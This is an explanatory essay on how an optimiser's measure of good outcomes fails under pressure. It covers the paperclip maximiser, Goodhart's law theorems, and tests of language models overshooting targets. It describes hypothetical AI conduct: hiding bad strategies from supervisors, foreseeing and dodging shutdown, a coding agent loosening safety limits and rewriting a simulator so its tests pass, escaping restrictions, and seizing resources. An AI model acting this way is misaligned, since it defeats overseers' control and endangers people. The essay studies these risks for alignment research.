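# Choosing a measure of good outcomes for an optimiser

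## The paperclip maximiser and what it is meant to show

An optimiser is a system that selects actions or outcomes because they score highly on some measure. Examples include a chess program that picks the moves leading to the positions it rates best, and a company that runs everything for quarterly profit. Someone has to choose the measure, and a bad choice does more damage the better the optimiser works. The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine of great intelligence that values only the number of paperclips and therefore turns the Earth, including its people, into paperclips. Philosophers and AI researchers have used it since 2003 to argue about what a powerful AI system might do with a badly chosen goal. It is harder to say what a well-chosen goal would be, a question that moral philosophers and welfare economists have worked on for longer than computer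 scientists have.

A car's route planner has the same problem on a small scale. Its objective, the measure it actually works to raise, is a score that improves as the predicted journey time falls. The driver cares about time, but also about safety, fuel and not speeding past a school as the children come out. Formal models use the term true utility for the full measure of what the people concerned want. Predicted journey time is a proxy for true utility, meaning an objective that stands in for what people want and captures only part of it. Suppose the planner compares only the three main roads into town. The quickest takes 24 minutes, and the driver is happy with it. If the planner also searches every lane and back street, it finds a 22-minute route that runs past the school gate. The score is better, but the driver is, on the whole, worse off. The objective was the same in both searches,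 but the second applied more optimisation pressure, which is how far and how effectively the optimiser pushes outcomes towards a higher score.

### Bostrom's machine and its disputed origin

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) mentions the paperclip machine in only two sentences. The paper is about superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. One of the sentences appears in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies. Bostrom writes there that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. It might serve humanity with no wish to rebel, or it might have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist with all its might any attempt to alter that goal. The other sentence appears in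 the discussion of risks, where a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine transforms "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities". Later retellings added the stationery company and its order for paperclips.

Bostrom also explained why the machine would not choose to change its goal. Suppose its top goal is X and it could rewrite itself to pursue Y instead. It evaluates that option, like every other, by its current goal, and a version of itself that pursued Y would bring about less X, so it keeps X. Bostrom limited this argument to systems with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal. Human beings, with their competing drives and ideals, may have no top goal at all. He considered the stability an advantage because a machine that started out friendly would stay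 friendly, so he recommended building superintelligence with an explicit goal structure.

He also described a less obvious failure, a "false utopia" that people might now judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. This is probably the more useful warning for anyone choosing a measure, because people are far more likely to approve a plausible utopia than a world full of paperclips.

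Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who was already writing about how to make AI "friendly", mentioned paperclips in public some months before Bostrom. On 11 March 2003, he wrote to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, and described hostile AIs as pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips. He added that this seems stupid to us only because we bring our full moral outlook to it. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden held from 28 July to 2 August that year. Authors usually submit conference papers months ahead, so the two men may have been writing at about the same time, and they knew each other's work. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky twice, on other matters, and credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky believes he wrote a still earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone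 who could find it. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, editors of the *Paperclip maximizer* entry have credited first Bostrom, then conversations between the two, then Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's public mention appears to have come first, but the dates don't establish who had the idea.

### A wrong goal, or a goal that nobody stated

Bostrom and Yudkowsky draw different lessons from the paperclip maximiser. In Bostrom's sentence, the programmers design the goal system badly, so the machine pursues the wrong goal they gave it. AI researchers call this outer misalignment. The Alignment Forum's entry, now titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, records Yudkowsky's later statement that he had instead meant what researchers call inner misalignment, in which people aim for some other, sensible goal but training produces a system with an internal goal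 that nobody stated.

Yudkowsky has told that story at some length. A company trains a research AI, perhaps only to obey orders safely. The engineers cannot read the networks they are adjusting. They patch each misbehaviour they notice, but some bad strategies survive because they arose in places that were harder to see. At some point the system seems to lock in to good behaviour, and at that same point it can predict what its supervisors reward and what they do not want to hear. The goal it ends up with grew out of something like a counter of reward signals on a chip. A tiny molecular structure happens to satisfy that goal most efficiently per gram of matter, and it is called a "squiggle" because it is shaped roughly like a paperclip. Nobody in this version asked for paperclips, and Yudkowsky regards the tale of a paperclip factory's AI as a distortion of his example. His message of March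 2003 is too short to show which lesson he had in mind.

Choosing a better measure fixes the problem of giving a system the wrong goal. It does not help when training produces a system that pursues something other than the measure, so even a designer with a perfect measure would still need a way to make the system pursue it. But designers have to train the system towards something, so they must choose a measure in either case.

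### The argument in four premises

Without the stationery, the argument goes like this:

1. Intelligence can serve almost any goal.
2. Resources help with almost any goal.
3. A count of paperclips has no point at which enough is enough.
4. Human needs are not in the count.

If all four are true, a powerful enough machine with that count as its objective will take whatever it can reach, including the land, energy and matter that people live on, even without malice. This further assumes that the machine is powerful enough, since a weak one with the same objective would only be a nuisance. Bostrom thought it plausible that the first superintelligence would have no rival and could thwart any attempt to stop it.

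### Intelligence can serve almost any goal

Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to this claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume similarly held that reason alone does not supply aims. Some sceptics about AI catastrophe accept much of the thesis. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps of the case for catastrophe he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the premise too full of jargon to judge.

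The modest form of the orthogonality thesis is about what could exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the thesis's defenders of moving from this to a far stronger claim, that we should expect almost no relation between intelligence and motives and therefore expect attempts at alignment to fail. The complaint is fair against anyone who treats an outcome as probable just because it is possible. Yudkowsky does hold the stronger view about outcomes. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, he and Nate Soares say that if people rush to build an AI more intelligent than themselves, it will most likely use up the Earth as raw material for whatever goal it has. They need separate grounds for that forecast, because a thought experiment cannot establish how likely an outcome is. The paperclip maximiser needs only the modest form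 of the thesis to serve as a warning about one kind of measure.

Others have doubted that such an intelligent machine would keep such a trivial goal. Keith Henson, for example, suggested that a machine which started thinking about what paperclips are for might switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers, which hold paper together better, and end up making magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004) replied in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, a message to another mailing list, that the target stays constant and learning changes only how the machine aims at it. Bostrom's point about self-rewriting explains why. People want paperclips for holding paper together, but a machine that ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips has no reason to count a report cover as an improvement.

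In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Steve Petersen (2016) developed something close to Henson's hunch into a philosophical argument. He started with the questions that "maximise paperclips" leaves open, such as whether staples count, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or one so flimsy that it snaps in use, or one that could never hold any paper because all the paper, and everyone who used it, has been made into clips. No programmer can settle every such question in advance, so a machine with a goal of any complexity must learn what its goal is. Learning needs a standard of correctness, but if the machine corrected its goal against some further goal, the further goal would be its real one. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard instead. The machine adjusts its beliefs and candidate goals until they fit together, and fit is too formal a standard to be a goal itself.

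Petersen brings in ethics through the machine's relation to other minds. A coherent planner has to cooperate with its own future selves, as Bostrom's argument about keeping one's goals already implies. But software can split and duplicate, so no sharp line separates a future self from a distinct successor with the same goal. Petersen then applies this reasoning to the machine's designers, who stand to it as it stands to its successors. In working out its own goal, the machine therefore looks to theirs and finds that they wanted *useful* paperclips. Even if one designer is a mad scientist with a grudge against an office supply store, she too has predecessors, and her goals have no sharp boundary with other people's. The machine ends up looking for coherence among everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

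Petersen put the chance that superintelligence would automatically turn out ethical at about 30%, because he found each step of the argument plausible but the whole chain much less so. The step back to the designers seems the weakest. People know that natural selection shaped their desires around reproduction, yet they use contraception without feeling that they contradict themselves. A machine could understand just as well why its designers wanted paperclips and regard this as only a fact about its origins. Petersen also concedes that his argument does not apply to a goal simple enough to write down in full. If programmers could specify a clip by its alloy, shape and size, and that were enough to start a superintelligence, he thinks we would still be in serious trouble.

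### Resources help with almost any goal

LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a reference entry by Yudkowsky and others, says the machine would seek matter and energy, technology for colonising galaxies, and the science needed to build that technology. A machine with quite a different goal would seek much the same things. In an example from the Alignment Forum, a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, might convert all available mass into computers. This overlap is usually called instrumental convergence, and several researchers have tried to prove versions of it as theorems about power-seeking.

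David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue power, and that many would pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Evidence for one of these claims is not in itself evidence for the next. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

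Thorstad argues that most of the theorems either establish only the weaker claims or assume too much to reach the strongest. One of them, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, rests on the fact that any desirable reward function can be rearranged into many undesirable ones. But engineers do not choose reward functions at random, so the claim that choosing a good one is hard needs a separate argument. Thorstad also objects that the agent in these models is a "wise fool", wise enough to defeat humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so.

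He also criticises a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares that divides the universe into regions. An agent moves resources among these regions to maximise the sum of its utilities over all of them. It loses no utility by draining a region to which it is indifferent, so it prefers to do so whenever the resources would yield more utility elsewhere.

These are serious objections to forecasts about AI in general, but they are weaker against the paperclip maximiser itself. Thorstad stays out of the bank because of his other goals, and the maximiser by definition has none. A machine that values only the number of paperclips would be indifferent to a region such as the inhabited parts of the Earth, unless people somehow added to the count. If anything, the bank example is useful to a designer, because it suggests that the danger comes from what the measure leaves out, and that giving real weight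 to other people's welfare would give the machine a reason to leave them their share.

### A count has no point of enough

The LessWrong entry defines the maximiser's utility as linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. "Linear" means that the next clip is worth as much as the first. An office manager who needs 10,000 clips puts no value on any more after that, but for the maximiser, a million clips that last a year add about 32 trillion clip-seconds however many it already has. The maximiser also has no reason to avoid risk. If it can have 900 million clips for certain, or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion clips that last as long, it takes the gamble because the expected yield is a billion clips.

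A designer could cap the number of paperclips that count towards the machine's goal. This would help somewhat, but a machine that maximises the probability of having reached the cap still gains a little from recounting the paperclips and guarding them.

The better objection is that today's AI systems are not built around one fixed count. Companies first train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, to predict text. They then train it to give answers and take actions that score well with human judges, automatic tests and learned scoring functions. No line of the program contains a utility function over the universe. Bostrom himself limited his argument that the machine keeps its top goal to systems that clearly have one. Thorstad adds that a system that scores well on one function in training may optimise a different function internally, and he notes that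 some philosophers doubt whether such systems will optimise any function internally.

An AI agent that writes software by choosing whichever actions make finished software most probable would find that controlling more computers helps. An agent may never consider this if training has given it the habits of a conscientious programmer instead. Researchers disagree about which kind of agent future training will favour, but the case for expecting literal maximisers is weaker than it looked when people expected to program goals by hand.

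The fixed measure is now in the training process, though, where engineers work to raise a score and a higher score always counts as better. The trained model may be much less single-minded than a paperclip maximiser, but people still chose the score, and tests on both current and older models show what can happen when a higher score doesn't serve the intended purpose.

### Human needs are not in the count

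A superintelligence would act on its makers' real intention only if its goal already made that intention matter. This limits the objection that it would surely know they did not want everything turned into paperclips. It also limits a similar suggestion from Bostrom himself, that designers need not always define a goal in full detail because they could have the superintelligence work out what they really meant, and so lower the risk from clumsy wording.

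An optimiser of this kind can know what people want without being motivated to provide it. It predicts what each action would lead to and ranks the predicted outcomes by its objective. Knowing what people want improves the predictions but doesn't change how it ranks them. A paperclip maximiser might foresee that its makers would be horrified, and it would use that knowledge to work out when they will try to switch it off, much as a confidence trickster uses his understanding of his victims' wishes to deceive them.

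Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a device with no understanding. The "Outcome Pump" resets time until it reaches a future that scores well on a function the user has defined. For safety, it has a Regret Button, and every wish automatically includes an enormous penalty for any future in which the user presses it. So the pump settles on a future in which a flaming beam falls on the user just as he reaches for the button. The user wanted to avoid outcomes he would regret, but the penalty applied only to pressing the button. A superintelligence, unlike the pump, would understand this difference, but that would not change its choice if its objective penalised only the pressing.

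Language models have changed this part of the debate. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, seemed to follow human directions and act within moral constraints pretty well. He said that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had never predicted that AIs would fail to understand human values. On his reading, they had expected it to be hard to *specify* those values, that is, to pin down which outcomes are valuable in a form that a machine could take as its target. A model that can tell good outcomes from bad ones roughly as a person would comes close to being such a specification.

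The usual answer is that getting an AI to care was always the hard part. Both sides may be right. Barnett's observation counts against the idea that human needs must stay out of the measure, because a designer who can consult a model with a fair grasp of those needs has little reason to use a measure that ignores them. It does not show that a much stronger optimiser, trained on the model's verdicts, would come to care about those needs, or that the verdicts would stay sound for the strange outcomes a very thorough search turns up. There are formal results on how incomplete measures behave under such a search.

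Replacing the paperclips with a humane goal is not enough by itself. The Alignment Forum gives the example of a machine that maximises smiles as a proxy for happiness by rearranging everyone's face or tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. A machine set to eliminate cancer could vaporise everybody who might get it. Bostrom recommended giving a superintelligence philanthropic values. He thought that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of its beneficence, but he left open how to understand that beneficence and how to divide it among them. A designer has to settle both questions before the machine has anything to optimise.

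## Why a measure that leaves things out fails under pressure

The route planner that sends a driver past the school gate is a small example of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark, in different words, in 1975. It concerned monetary policy, where, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, statistical regularities tended to collapse once people used them for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it a year later.

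Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, imagines a university department that counts publications as a proxy for research success. At first the research improves along with the count. But the count leaves out originality and significance, and the staff have limited time. They end up publishing many variations on one paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

Goodhart's law is too sweeping if taken literally. Journey time was already the planner's target when it chose the 24-minute route, and the driver was happy with that route. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result of optimising a proxy depends on the gap between the proxy and true utility, and especially on how often that gap is very large. Suppose an exam mark is ability plus error. If the errors are all modest, the highest marks still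 go to able candidates. If a few candidates have bought the answers, they get the very highest marks, and an employer who hires only from the top handful selects for cheating. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law "weak" where further pressure on the proxy is useless and "strong" where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi also treat the "benign" case, where further pressure still helps.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance which case applies to a general-purpose AI. That would require a mathematical description of the true goal, and people use a proxy because they don't have one. They then call the harmful case a plausible default. This goes beyond the proofs, which cover particular families of probability distributions, and not knowing how large the errors get is no evidence that they are large. The better reason they give is that the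 gap between the proxy and the true goal can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained.

### A limited budget and an incomplete proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of numerical attributes, such as advertising revenue or community well-being. True utility rises with every attribute, but each attribute also uses up resources, and a state of the world is feasible only if its total resource use stays within a fixed limit. Every attribute has a lowest possible value. A machine then changes the world step by step to raise a proxy that depends on some of the attributes but not all, and the paper calls the rest "unmentioned". The only assumptions about the machine's route are that it stays within the resource limit and eventually gets the proxy as high as that limit allows.

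Their Theorem 1 is that if the machine's changes settle down to a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Suppose that some unmentioned attribute, say the diversity of the content on a website, is still above its minimum in the final state. The machine could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, because diversity isn't part of it, and this would free some of the budget. The machine could then use that budget to increase an attribute that the proxy does include, which would raise the score. So the state did not have the highest possible score and could not have been final.

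The proof holds however much people care about the unmentioned attribute. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same reasoning in a model of economic growth where an AI maximises one kind of consumption. The AI's objective omits another kind that people need to survive, such as fresh water or oxygen. Providing this second kind uses resources and adds nothing to the objective, so the AI provides the minimum, which is typically none.

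Theorem 1 does not by itself prove that anyone is worse off, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. The lowest value may be tolerable, or gains elsewhere may outweigh the loss.

### Improvement first, then loss

The worked example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have finite attention and the screen has finite space, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement into the proxy.

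Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. This uses the whole budget, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. The system then raises revenue and engagement and lowers diversity and well-being to stay within the budget, keeping the two attributes in each pair equal.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
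|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete proxy works well up to the third row, where true utility reaches 20, the most this budget allows. After that, the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls. By the fifth row all the gains in true utility are gone, and the last 1% increase in the proxy lowers it by another 1.9 units. A designer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress throughout.

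Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turn by sensitivity, roughly the true utility an attribute adds per unit of budget it uses. The budget an attribute uses grows with its square, so raising an attribute takes more budget the higher it already is. At the start, a little more budget adds seven times as much true utility when spent on revenue as when spent on well-being. At 5 each, it adds the same amount wherever it is spent. In the fifth row, well-being has the sevenfold advantage, but the machine keeps taking budget away from it because well-being adds nothing to the score. Choosing a different pair of attributes for the proxy would not have helped, because with a floor of zero every pair ends at the same 14.1.

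### When the loss has no floor

The damage in this example stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 covers cases where an unmentioned attribute can fall much further. Its condition is about the set of all states that are within budget and have at least a chosen level of true utility, ignoring for now the lower limits on the attributes. This set must be compact whichever level is chosen, however low. "Compact" here means that the set includes its own edges and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either over budget or worse than the chosen level.

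If this compactness condition holds, fully optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will bring true utility down to any given level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without compactness, there is no such general guarantee.

The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that, among the feasible states at or above the chosen level, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the machine can lower an attribute the proxy omits and use the freed resources to raise one it includes, which increases the score. The new state is feasible but scores higher than every feasible state at or above the chosen level, so it must fall below that level. A machine that seeks the highest possible score must therefore end up below it too.

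An example with two attributes shows how this failure happens. Let the proxy be *a*, the attribute it leaves out be *k*, and true utility be *a* + *k*. Both attributes may be negative, but they must satisfy e^*a* + e^*k* ≤ 2, where e is about 2.718. True utility is highest when *a* = *k* = 0, where it equals 0. Suppose that the machine starts there and raises *a*. Since e^*k* is always positive, e^*a* must stay below 2, so *a* must stay below about 0.6931. As *a* approaches that limit, e^*k* must approach zero, which means *k* falls without limit. The machine can therefore raise the proxy by less than 0.7 in total, while people's loss of true utility has no limit. When *a* is 0.5, *k* is about −1.05 and true utility is about −0.5. True utility falls to about −4.4 when *a* is 0.69, and to about −7.4 when *a* is 0.693.

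If the budget is *a* + *k* ≤ 0 instead, each extra unit of *a* always requires giving up exactly one unit of *k*. The machine can raise *a* to 1,000 by lowering *k* to −1,000, and true utility is still 0. The states within the budget that have a true utility of at least −1 form an endless diagonal strip, so the condition fails. A machine that wasted *k* along the way would still reduce true utility while its score rose, but maximising *a* doesn't force it to waste *k*. A limited budget therefore isn't enough to guarantee a loss. The exchange also has to get worse as it goes on, because each further unit of the mentioned attribute is worth less to people or uses up more of everything else. Much of what people want seems to behave like this.

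Neth finds the compactness condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it can hold even when optimising the proxy leaves people better off, since lower limits on the attributes can limit the loss. In Neth's example, the attributes are happiness and beauty, neither of which can be negative, and the machine maximises happiness alone. If both start at 3, true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, the machine reaches the same final state, but true utility rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. The condition holds in both cases. It is too strong because it rules out any true utility with a worst possible level, even though a proxy can still do damage when there is such a level. Neth prefers to ask whether the best feasible states have some unmentioned feature above its minimum. If they do, Theorem 1 is enough to show that a machine which fully optimises the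 proxy will not reach them.

The harm from leaving something out of a measure therefore depends on how bad its minimum would be. Diversity in a news feed and oxygen in the air both have a minimum of zero, but losing all the diversity would be a nuisance, while losing all the oxygen would be fatal. Both theorems also assume that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under further assumptions, people can avoid the loss by revising the proxy as they go.

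### Measures that leave nothing out

Adding the missing attributes to a measure may not fix it, because a measure can include every attribute and still trade them off wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an AI that runs a restaurant kitchen. The AI's measure includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and the AI has accurate data on both. Yet some measures that rise with both attributes score highest when the kitchen serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is nil. The paper proves a general version of this for worlds with bounded attributes. Some measure that counts every attribute in the right direction gives its highest score to the state people like least among those in which no attribute can rise unless another falls.

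How much this matters depends on the size of the error. If the content system's proxy includes all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement twice the weight of the other two, the system settles at about 6.3 each for revenue and engagement and 3.2 each for the others. True utility is then 19.0 out of a possible 20, so in this example roughly correct weights keep most of the value. If the weights are a hundred to one, true utility ends at 14.3, hardly better than if the proxy had left well-being out.

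Cross and colleagues also consider a measure that is right about nearly every state and badly wrong about one. In their example, a railway AI controls two switches with four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. The AI's measure matches the first three values but assigns 1.0 to the collision, so the AI chooses the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that when the possible states form a continuous range, any test that tolerates any error, however small, will pass at least one measure of this kind.

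This result concerns what is possible, and Cross and colleagues point out that it doesn't give the probability that training would produce such a measure. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a measure's only mistake fell on the collision. This is less remarkable if the measure makes many mistakes, because an optimiser selects the state with the highest score, so a few greatly overrated states can decide the outcome.

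A measure can also include something that doesn't belong in it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models an agent that earns a large reward at its final goal and must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. An intermediate state on the way to the goal has no value in itself, but the proxy gives it a twentieth of the final reward. If the agent can earn a final reward of 100 about once every 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal averages 0.1 a step. Staying in the intermediate state earns 5 a step, so the agent stays there permanently.

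### How many bits a safe objective needs

Omissions, wrong weights and misplaced rewards can all be dangerous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures how much a designer would have to tell a machine to make its objective safe. The unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the paper's model, the designer fixes a proxy in advance. The machine then learns how the world works and picks the plan with the highest expected score on that proxy. The score depends only on the outcome, meaning the whole history of what happens, such as every prompt and log file that a coding agent will ever encounter.

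Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. "Contemporary value" is the best true utility one can expect from a plan made in complete ignorance of both the world and people's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with random settings falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. "Primordial value" is the best one can expect when a highly competent machine pursues an objective that has nothing to do with what people want. Such a machine might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable, so Marklund and colleagues expect primordial value to be close to zero and contemporary value to be well above it. They place a safety threshold between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic. If the threshold is close to contemporary value, even a machine that leaves people moderately worse off than a useless one would count as catastrophic.

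They illustrate the danger with a coding agent at an electricity company, whose score depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid this trick after discovering it, but it is difficult to rule out every such trick beforehand.

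Their Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information about true utility that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ D ÷ p, where D = t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))

Here t is the safety threshold, and q is the baseline, which is primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D measures how far the proxy has to shift the odds from q to t. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable machine could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the worlds the designer thinks possible, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome.

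A simplified example shows why we divide by p. Suppose that every outcome is either safe or unsafe and carries one of a million labels at random. The world will allow only the outcomes with one label, and the designer doesn't know which. The machine will choose the highest-scoring outcome that the world allows. The designer therefore needs a million separate lists, one for each label, with a safe outcome at the top of enough of them. Getting one list right takes D bits on average. Each outcome's safety is independent of the others', so work on one list doesn't help with the next, and the total is a million times D.

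With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a million, D is half of 8.97 minus half of 1.00, or about 3.98 bits, and the bound is about 4 million bits. That is half a megabyte, roughly the text of one novel. A person who says which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million such answers. This would be expensive, but a large AI company could pay for it.

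Marklund and colleagues reach their much gloomier conclusion by using far more extreme figures. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. The terabytes are hard to justify from the formula, because D grows only logarithmically as the baseline falls. Lowering the baseline from one in a thousand to one in a million raises D from 4 bits to 9. For D to reach a terabyte with the threshold at 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Describing one outcome in full may well take terabytes, but the designer only has to identify some safe outcome. If one in a thousand outcomes is safe, this takes about ten bits.

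The paper's first theorem assumes that no short rule excludes almost all possible strings of log files at once. "No gibberish" is such a rule, so the fact that nearly every possible string is gibberish doesn't justify treating safe outcomes as that rare. Attainability affects the bound much more directly. At one chance in a trillion, the same D gives about 500 gigabytes.

### Whether one judgement helps with the next

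The theorem treats the true utility of each outcome as a separate random draw. Learning that people would like a year with clean water and no blackouts would therefore give no information about the same year with one more email in it. With human values, a single fact can apply to many outcomes. Knowing that people need oxygen, for example, is enough to judge an enormous number of them. In the content example, true utility fits in a single line of text, and the designer's mistake is to leave out half of that line.

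Marklund and colleagues admit this limitation, and their Theorem 2 is a first attempt to deal with it. They sort outcomes into known, independent groups, and every outcome in a group has the same true utility. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance that the machine can reach a group. They argue that generalisation is unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. If this is exactly true, p does not change. Otherwise, a group should be easier to reach than a single outcome, which would lower the bound.

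The result is extremely sensitive to that assumption. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are attainable only together, p is one in a million and the bound is still 4 million bits. If each has its own independent chance, the probability that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the bound falls to about six bits. Real outcomes presumably fall between these extremes, but the theorem gives no way to tell where.

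Because p refers to the group that is easiest to reach, one easy group is also enough to make the bound trivial. "The machine does nothing and life goes on as before" looks like a good candidate, although "as before" would itself be hard to turn into a measure of outcomes.

The theorem is therefore weak evidence that a safe objective needs an impossible amount of information. It does show that the amount needed depends on how far a judgement about one outcome carries over to outcomes nobody has considered. The theorem also applies only to machines under full optimisation pressure, and Marklund and colleagues prove that a sufficiently constrained machine can do some good with very few bits.

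### Whether almost any goal ends in extinction

The most drastic claim of this kind is that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) call this "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" in *Extinction Risks from AI* and take no position on whether it is true. They call this the weak version because it leaves open how much optimisation would be needed and whether any real machine could supply it, so someone could accept it and still expect no disaster.

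A representative argument starts from the claim that any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because ideas such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in physical terms. A machine with an imperfect goal would then, like the paperclip maximiser, have reason to take apart things people need to live. And restrictions will not contain a sufficiently powerful machine. A robot that must stay inside a chalk circle might talk a person into acting for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody has thought of.

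The argument doesn't establish that an imperfect measure would be fatal. The content system with weights of two to one still delivered 19 of a possible 20 under unlimited pressure, though its measure was imperfect. An imperfect goal that gave real weight to people's survival might likewise leave them alive. Supporters of the claim need a reason to think errors in a real specification would be more like a missing attribute, or the railway AI's high score for a collision, than like the content system's imperfect weights.

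Formal models are unlikely to settle this soon. Kovarik and colleagues list four requirements a model must meet to test the argument. Its basic building blocks can't include the things people care about, it must be possible to dismantle almost everything in the model, some outcomes must represent extinction, and the machine must have some way to get around its restrictions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model fails the first requirement because community well-being is one of its basic quantities. Each requirement makes a model harder to solve, and a model that met them all might be too complex for rigorous proofs.

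A full experimental test would require a machine powerful enough to kill everyone if the hypothesis is true. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suspect that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the danger, if it exists, though they leave open that researchers could study the question in smaller parts.

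## What happened when real systems were given a number to raise

Nobody can safely build a paperclip maximiser to see what it does, but researchers can study much weaker systems built to raise a score. They have trained chatbots to win over simulated customers, and compared the posts a social network picks with the posts its users say they want. In 2025, OpenAI unintentionally ran a similar experiment on the public.

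### Keeping two levels steady

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would show runaway maximising in tasks that should discourage it. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each of four simulated tasks. At every step, the model received a few numbers about its situation, replied with an amount to harvest or consume, and received a reward, all as text.

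Two of the tasks imitated homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar steady. The model had to hold one level, or two independent levels, near a target of 100 while random changes pushed them up and down. It lost reward for overshooting as well as for falling short. In a third task, the model harvested potatoes from a stock that regrew more slowly the more the model took. In the fourth, it divided up to ten units a step between two goals. Each further unit for a goal added less reward than the one before, so the model got more reward by keeping the two totals roughly even.

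Both models mostly managed the single level. With two levels, both often drove one of them far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began occasionally consuming too much for the second level at step 8. At step 31 it consumed 15 units, and then, with a few interruptions, it raised the amount by five each step until it consumed 325 units at step 99. The level finished 10,978 above its target. Two other runs went wrong more slowly, from about steps 42 and 67, and finished 227 and 131 above the target. The model could not lower a level directly, but it could have stopped consuming and waited.

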